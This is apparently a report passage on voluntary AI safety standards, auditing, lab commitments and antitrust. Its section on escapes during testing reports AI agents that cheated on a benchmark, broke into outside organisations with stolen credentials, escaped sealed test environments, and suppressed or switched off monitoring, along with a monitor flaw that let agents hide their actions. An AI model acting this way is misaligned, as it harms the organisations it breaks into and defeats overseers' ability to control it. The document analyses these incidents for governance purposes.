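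SAFA's scope is narrower, as its standards would apply only to frontier models and their developers. Appia intends to cover models, finished applications and the companies that use them, and to help companies show that they meet obligations from laws, contracts or industry codes. An employer might therefore use Appia's specifications to check a recruitment tool, and might learn from a SAFA assessment that the underlying model had passed a cybersecurity test. Google and OpenAI are involved in both bodies. If the two coordinated, a SAFA result could become part of the evidence that Appia passes along, but neither has announced such an arrangement.

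### Who checks the auditors?

In the ISO system, accreditation bodies check the companies that issue certificates. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set out the competence and independence those companies need to certify others under ISO/IEC 42001. The Accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would gain business if the Accord required accreditation, though it also has experience working under such rules.

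SAFA plans to accredit auditors, but its founders are three of the labs those auditors would examine. An auditor that failed OpenAI might worry about losing its accreditation from a body that OpenAI helps to fund. SAFA's choice of staff could ease or increase that worry. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both have obvious expertise, but METR might want accreditation itself, and Christiano has ties to OpenAI. The organisers had not approached everyone on their list, so these appointments may never happen.

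The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" slightly overstates this, since AISI is a government body and published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra, although it too depends on labs for early access. The paper proposes a separate body to provide accreditation, funding and independence, and it is right to treat funding as part of the problem. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a more agreeable one, and accreditation alone doesn't remove that temptation. If a clearinghouse assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, labs could not make that switch.

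California's AB 1405 centres on a registry of AI auditors. Under the 2025 text of the bill, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. A buyer could use such a registry to find out who an auditor is and whom to complain to, but enrolment is weaker evidence of competence than accreditation because it doesn't require anyone to watch the auditor work.

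Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, so a lab there will not be able to avoid an audit by declining to sign a voluntary commitment. How useful the audits are to a buyer will depend on what the auditor measures the lab against. If the auditor checks only whether a lab followed its own safety framework, a lab with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one with a strict framework.

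### Reusing evidence, and its dangers

Buyers of the same model can save money by sharing one assessment of it. If a hundred insurers each spent £50,000 checking how the lab protects the model and how well the model resists hidden instructions, they would spend £5 million in total, mostly on repeating one another's work. A single £500,000 assessment could be far more thorough than any of theirs and still save them 90 per cent. If the assessor ran the same tests on several labs' models, the insurers could also compare suppliers, which they can't do when each lab picks its own tests. Small insurers would gain most, because they could not have afforded a proper check of their own.

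A less obvious drawback of a shared assessment is that everyone who relies on it shares the assessor's mistakes. If each of the hundred insurers had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a particular fault, there would be a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one found it. A single assessment would have to be very good to match that. In practice, the insurers would probably use similar tests and miss similar faults, and one that found the fault might not tell the other 99. A shared assessment would work better if customers could report faults to the assessor, who could then correct it for everyone.

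A certificate can reassure buyers about something nobody examined. The French company PIP made breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while holding European certification. A patient who saw the certificate would naturally have assumed that someone had checked what was inside the implants, but the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, and PIP hid the silicone before the inspectors' announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits, although it must act on signs that something is wrong.

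A similar misunderstanding could happen with AI even if nobody cheats. The lab could truthfully show that its model resists jailbreaks, the host that it isolates customers' data, and a gateway vendor that its product enforces payment limits. Together the three documents might look like proof that the insurer's agent is safe, even though no assessor had checked whether the agent correctly applies the insurer's exclusion for gradual leaks. The insurer could therefore hold all three certificates and still keep refusing valid claims.

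A hurried buyer can misread even a carefully worded risk rating. In November 2026 Reflection AI, which lets anyone download its model Beam, reported that the model's added risk was "limited" in each of the four categories it assessed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) notes that the company did not find that Beam posed no danger. Reflection also acknowledges that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A business that bought a modified version of Beam from an integrator could not rely on the original rating without knowing what the integrator had changed.

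These dangers are a reason to limit the evidence buyers reuse, but not to make every buyer start again. The insurer can reasonably accept someone else's evidence about how a lab protects its model from theft, because the insurer's instructions and claim forms don't affect that protection. Evidence about resistance to hidden instructions can help the insurer choose a model, but it still needs to test the agent it has built. Only the insurer can supply evidence about wrongful refusals, unless a vendor has tested the same product on the insurer's policies.

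A good shared assessment would list what it did not cover as prominently as what it did. It would also list the changes that would make it out of date. Certification bodies are used to companies that change slowly enough for a three-year certificate, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days.

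## Have the labs kept their shared commitments?

The leading labs have done much of what they promised about testing and publishing, but several have weakened their promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. The labs control most of the evidence, so a more exact assessment is hard.

### Scores for what companies disclose

The most systematic study covers the promises that AI companies first made to the White House in 2023, which 16 companies had accepted by 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

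The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. That could mean the Forum helps its members keep their promises, or just that it attracts large labs with plenty to publish.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since the companies had promised to protect them but not to explain how, and a detailed explanation might help thieves. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The 53 per cent is therefore closer to the share of promises that an outsider could confirm than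 to the share that companies kept. The share kept could also be lower than 53 per cent, since a company may describe a practice that it doesn't follow.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because it had a deadline and the result is public. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral AI to publish a full one. At least two of the sixteen companies therefore still seemed to be breaking this promise more than a year after the deadline.

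The promise to publish a framework also requires fairly little. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. A framework without such a procedure fulfills the promise but would not necessarily stop a dangerous release.

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, though not all of them graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades.

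| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral AI | F | F | F |

Only a few of the indicators concern promises the companies made. Others, such as whether a company works with the military or has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, reflect the institute's own view of good conduct, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade.

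The index has the same limitation as the 2025 study. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the institute's questionnaire, so some of that fall may reflect missing answers rather than worse conduct.

A buyer should also be careful with the grades because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, they do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. Our insurer would learn almost nothing about wrongly refused claims from comparing Anthropic's C+ with OpenAI's C.

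### Promises that changed

A lab can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's original framework, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise was no longer in the framework.

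Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But in the 2023 version, Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and the new version didn't describe them in detail. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but not in the main list of changes on its website. It was following the policy in force, but a customer who remembered the original promise would have had to compare documents to learn that the promise no longer applied.

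Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace.

Other labs have made similar exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and then announce the adjustment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. The institute's reviewers call this a "moving goalpost".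 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) presents the same findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

The labs' argument has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped work in 2026, many of its customers would probably have moved to OpenAI, and other labs would have kept releasing more powerful models. But this is mainly a reason to seek an agreement that all labs will stop, and Anthropic dropped its pledge before any such agreement existed. Also, if the exceptions let each of four labs relax its safeguards because a rival has done so, a single release by the least careful lab could allow the other three to relax theirs. OpenAI's conditions would slow this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

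Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute observes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to go first. The proposals also do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

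Dropping a pause pledge is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to go ahead with a model that is too risky, but it isn't in itself a breach. A lab would breach the promise only by going ahead with a model above the risk limit it set for itself, and it can raise that limit.

### Escapes during testing

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Associated Press reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. California's complaint against OpenAI says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed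 cyberattacks.

Outsiders have investigated this incident more closely than most incidents, but under tight limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers from two non-profits had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

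The attack bears on each of the main joint commitments differently.

| Commitment | What it required of OpenAI in July 2026 | How the attack compares |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Security tests before release, and protection of unreleased model weights | Failure despite compliance: the attack began during a security test, and the promises don't cover containing a model under test |
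| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Keeping severe risks below a level that OpenAI chose | Gap: OpenAI's framework demanded safeguards during development only at the Critical level, where it had not yet placed any model |
| EU code, 2025 | Assessing the risk of loss of control and reporting serious incidents | Possible breach: the EU's AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient and is investigating |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Nothing, because nobody had signed it yet | No breach |

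The gap in OpenAI's framework is serious because a lab usually learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, but the framework's strictest safeguards start only after the lab has decided that the model is Critical. A model can therefore be most dangerous to outsiders during the tests that would reveal the danger. Labs could close the gap by sealing every test environment as if the model inside were already Critical.

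California's attorney general says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI says the attack is evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, and that it is building more isolated environments. If the attorney general is right about what OpenAI knew, the company was careless, but that wouldn't show that it broke a joint commitment, because the commitments contained so little about how to run a test.

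On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Here too, the harm came from the kind of testing the lab had promised in 2023. The breaches are best described as a failure that happened even though Anthropic kept its promise to test, and that was made possible by the lack of any shared rule on containment.

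The Accord's clause on unintended hacking partly closes that gap. A lab whose test agents broke into another company in 2027 would struggle to claim it had kept the Accord. The new internal controls will also need to be strong. In early October, days after signing, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This did not breach the Accord, because the deadlines for its controls were still months away.

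### The training pauses

The labs also took steps in 2026 that delayed their work and probably cost them money. In August, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

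OpenAI's pause in August is the best evidence that a lab's written commitments can change what it does. The company stopped work while it brought Astra's safeguards up to its framework's requirements for the Critical level.

Anthropic paused some work six months after removing its general pledge, so a lab doesn't need a pledge in order to stop. But both companies' pauses were partial, came after embarrassing incidents and lasted only as long as the companies chose. A pledge to pause matters most when a lab would much rather continue, for example because a rival is about to overtake it. A few weeks in the summer of 2026 are little evidence of what either company would do in that situation.

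### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a lab with access similar to an employee's, could reduce dependence on what labs choose to disclose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" too. Both pledges go further than the Accord.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they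 assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture helps businesses use AI, which is an advantage for deployers because it might notice a risk to an insurer that a specialist in biological weapons would miss. But it earns money from that work, so its independence is in doubt.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October, with the non-profit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence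 because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

OpenAI had tried something similar before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

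The pilot shows why access matters, since an outsider testing the finished model could hardly have found a gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring. The pilot also compares well with a more ordinary evaluation in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the API and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements' terms are much narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

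| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and OpenAI decides which staff it may freely talk to |
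| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

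According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

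Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may also hesitate to answer an assessor's questions, whatever the reason for the dismissals. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

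OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord doesn't define how much access an auditor should have, so these agreements may well satisfy it. They don't yet satisfy Altman's September pledge of employee-like access, which would ordinarily include using Slack and speaking to most colleagues without permission. The first assessments could still lead to broader ones, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second with deeper access in early 2027.

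The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices. But for now, the AI Office's investigators and California's lawyers are best placed to establish whether OpenAI has broken a promise.

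## Do voluntary shared standards reduce risk?

Voluntary shared standards probably reduce severe risks somewhat but barely reduce ordinary deployment harms. The labs' record can't settle the question because it covers little more than three years. Other industries have regulated themselves for much longer, and their results depended heavily on who monitored compliance and what happened to companies that broke the rules.

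### Why rivals might want a common rule

Suppose one lab spends two months testing a model while a competitor releases a similar model untested. The careful lab loses customers, and the public is hardly safer, because the untested model is on sale anyway. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites earlier work by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that describes this as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its own interest not to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. No lab paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

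If every lab has to test for two months, none falls behind the others by testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind makes roughly this argument. He warns that the commercial and geopolitical race leaves too little time to get AI right, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Under his plan, labs would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found a major risk. He told Axios that the other lab leaders broadly agree: "This is where the industry needs to go."

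Even without penalties, labs have a reason to take part in sharing information about threats, because a lab that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival can block it the same day. They also have some reason to share less than they receive, since a lab's own warnings mostly help its competitors.

Voluntary rules can also change more quickly than laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. A standards body could add a test for a new hacking technique in weeks, whereas a legislature might need a year. But labs can loosen voluntary rules just as fast, as several did with their pledges to pause.

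Most of the best-known supporters of shared standards also want legislation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei favours a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis would start with voluntary participation. OpenAI's Sam Altman also welcomes federal rules, but Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that his company need not "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

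Mark Zuckerberg's view that each company should answer for the safety of its own products has some merit. If every lab follows the same flawed standard, they all make the same mistake, while separate approaches would show which safeguards work best. But his view doesn't solve the racing problem, because a lab doesn't bear most of the harm when its model helps someone attack a hospital. According to 李, public objections from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled the plan for a public-private regulator, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

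### When breaking the rule pays

A lab that cares only about money will follow a shared rule if the expected loss from breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose the lab gains 6 units by skipping a test that all the labs have agreed to run, and loses 20 if someone finds out. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the gain, so the lab skips the test. The expected loss equals the gain at a 30 per cent chance of detection. At 40 per cent, the expected loss is 8, so the lab runs the test.

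Changing the other two numbers moves that point a long way:

| Situation | Gain from breaking the rule | Loss if someone finds out | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 20 | Above 30% |
| A rival is about to take the lead | 12 | 20 | Above 60% |
| The only penalty is some bad publicity | 6 | 8 | Above 75% |
| Customers barely notice | 6 | 5 | The rule fails even if detection is certain |

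The Accord sets no fine for violations, so a lab that is caught faces only the penalties that customers, investors and prosecutors choose to impose. A lab can also keep the chance of detection low by limiting what outsiders see. Embedded evaluators would raise that chance, so the details of their access matter a great deal.

The example leaves out the people a lab might harm. If skipping the test exposes others to an expected loss of 500, that loss matters to society but doesn't change the lab's calculation. A rule that holds in this sense may still be too weak to prevent much harm.

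It also treats a breach as a clear event, but nobody can catch a lab breaking a promise to have "robust" controls until someone defines "robust". And it assumes that breaches are deliberate, but OpenAI did not calculate that letting its agents into Hugging Face was worth the expected penalty. A larger penalty might have made the company more careful about its test environment, but that effect would have been less direct than the example suggests.

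The example covers only financial motives, but many people at these companies believe the risks are real and would run the tests anyway. A standard can help them win arguments with colleagues who want to release a model sooner.

### Chemical plants, reactors and stockbrokers

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme. American manufacturers adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside inspection and no real sanctions.

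King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used official records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

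This is strong evidence that a shared promise is not enough to make companies improve. A poor performer can join, benefit from the group's reputation and change very little. The evidence doesn't prove that membership slowed any company's improvement, because the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture. Of the three industries here, this one most resembles the AI industry under the Accord, since the signatories are competitors and face no formal penalty.

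*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents at chemical plants instead, and found that participation in Responsible Care reduced them. A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, so members press one another to prevent it, while routine emissions rarely make the news. If AI labs behave the same way, their standards will do more to prevent another Hugging Face incident than to prevent wrongly refused insurance claims.

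Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced engineers, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and discusses the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives, who do not want their peers to see them ranked last. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's findings into account.

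Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed case study, credits INPO with a large improvement in how utilities ran their reactors. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant could close every plant. But Rees describes how much INPO relied on the federal regulator. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after operators were found asleep on duty, and the owner's top executives left only after that shutdown and a complaint from INPO to the company's board.

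Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so Rees could not compare members with nonmembers, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. Utilities seldom competed for customers in the 1980s, so one could tell another about a faulty valve without hurting its own business. AI labs do compete, so a lab that describes its training problems to OpenAI is helping a direct rival. Like the utilities, the labs fear a disaster at another company, and the events of summer 2026 probably increased that fear.

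FINRA, the model for SAFA, has the strongest powers. It writes rules, licenses brokers, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Misconduct is still fairly common. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year.

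The study shows that a self-regulator can keep records good enough for outsiders to find its weaknesses, which no AI standards body yet does. It can't show how much worse advisers would behave without FINRA. FINRA's task is easier in one respect, because it can compare thousands of similar brokers, while SAFA would examine a handful of labs whose products change every few months.

| Body or programme | Must companies take part? | Who checks? | What can follow a breach? |
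|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | Only to stay in the trade association | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little in practice |
| INPO | In practice, yes | Visiting engineers | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs and action by the regulator |
| FINRA | Most brokers, by law | FINRA, under a federal agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| The Accord | No | An auditor each company selects | Loss of reputation |
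| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Whether the rules favour the companies that write them

Complying with a safety rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of a lab's revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, and 20 per cent if it is $100 million. The large lab may therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rival can't afford, even if the rule does little for safety.

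Several competitors and critics think the leading labs want shared standards to strengthen their own market position. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* quotes the French lab Mistral AI as saying that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". The newsletter AI Central argues that the Accord's value to its signatories lies in its sentence about later codification. If Congress copies the four layers into law, the signatories will have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else has to. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei in particular of seeking rules that would entrench his company.

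Some developers are outside the arrangements. The state-run China Daily described the proposed cooperation as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily has its own interests, but Chinese developers build capable models that businesses can download, and no American standards body would bind those developers. The Paris declaration also lacks the signatures of Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

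A rule can be good even if it benefits the companies that propose it. Strict tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, for example, would probably benefit both large labs and everyone else. It makes more sense to judge a rule by how it treats small companies and newcomers. Anthropic's proposed federal law does reasonably well by that measure. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. SAFA will be harder to defend if three large labs decide what counts as a frontier model and smaller developers have no vote.

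### How far competitors may cooperate

A common rule works because the labs all follow it, but an agreement between competitors on how to behave can violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is the classic example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause closely resembles one.

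The features that would make a coordinated pause work also make it look illegal under antitrust law. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a lab whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it, and other labs then stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, the legal risk is small, but so is the chance that they all stop. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract is also strong evidence for a plaintiff. If each lab contracts separately with a common auditor, the legal risk and the chance that the pause holds are both in between.

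Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the company that signed the Accord as xAI) and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut"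 of replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

The case is pending and looks difficult for the plaintiffs. They need to prove an agreement, and a public post saying that Amodei is right doesn't commit anyone to a date, a limit or a particular model. A signed pacing agreement would give later plaintiffs much stronger evidence of one.

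Amodei had expected the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

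Reaction to the request for an antitrust exemption has mostly been skeptical. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing laws are enough, and so does the Justice Department's former antitrust chief, Jonathan Kanter. Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One panelist warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

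Guidance seems a better remedy than an exemption, because most of what SAFA plans doesn't need one. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and a warning about a jailbreak is very similar. Common tests also carry little antitrust risk if each lab still decides when to release its model and smaller rivals can take part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the two agencies are already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could use the revision to say when a pause triggered by a failed safety test would get the more lenient treatment.

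The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers protection, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as only partial. The act gives qualifying standards bodies the more lenient rule-of-reason treatment. To qualify, a body must be open and balance the interests of those affected. A body that three labs run for themselves might not qualify, so admitting smaller developers and customers could help SAFA legally as well as politically.

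Deployers have their own reasons to want cooperation between labs kept narrow. If the labs could discuss anything in the name of safety, they might agree to cap their liability to customers at 12 months' fees, or to deny everyone audit rights. Competition between labs is one of the few things that might get our insurer better terms.

### What could give the promises force

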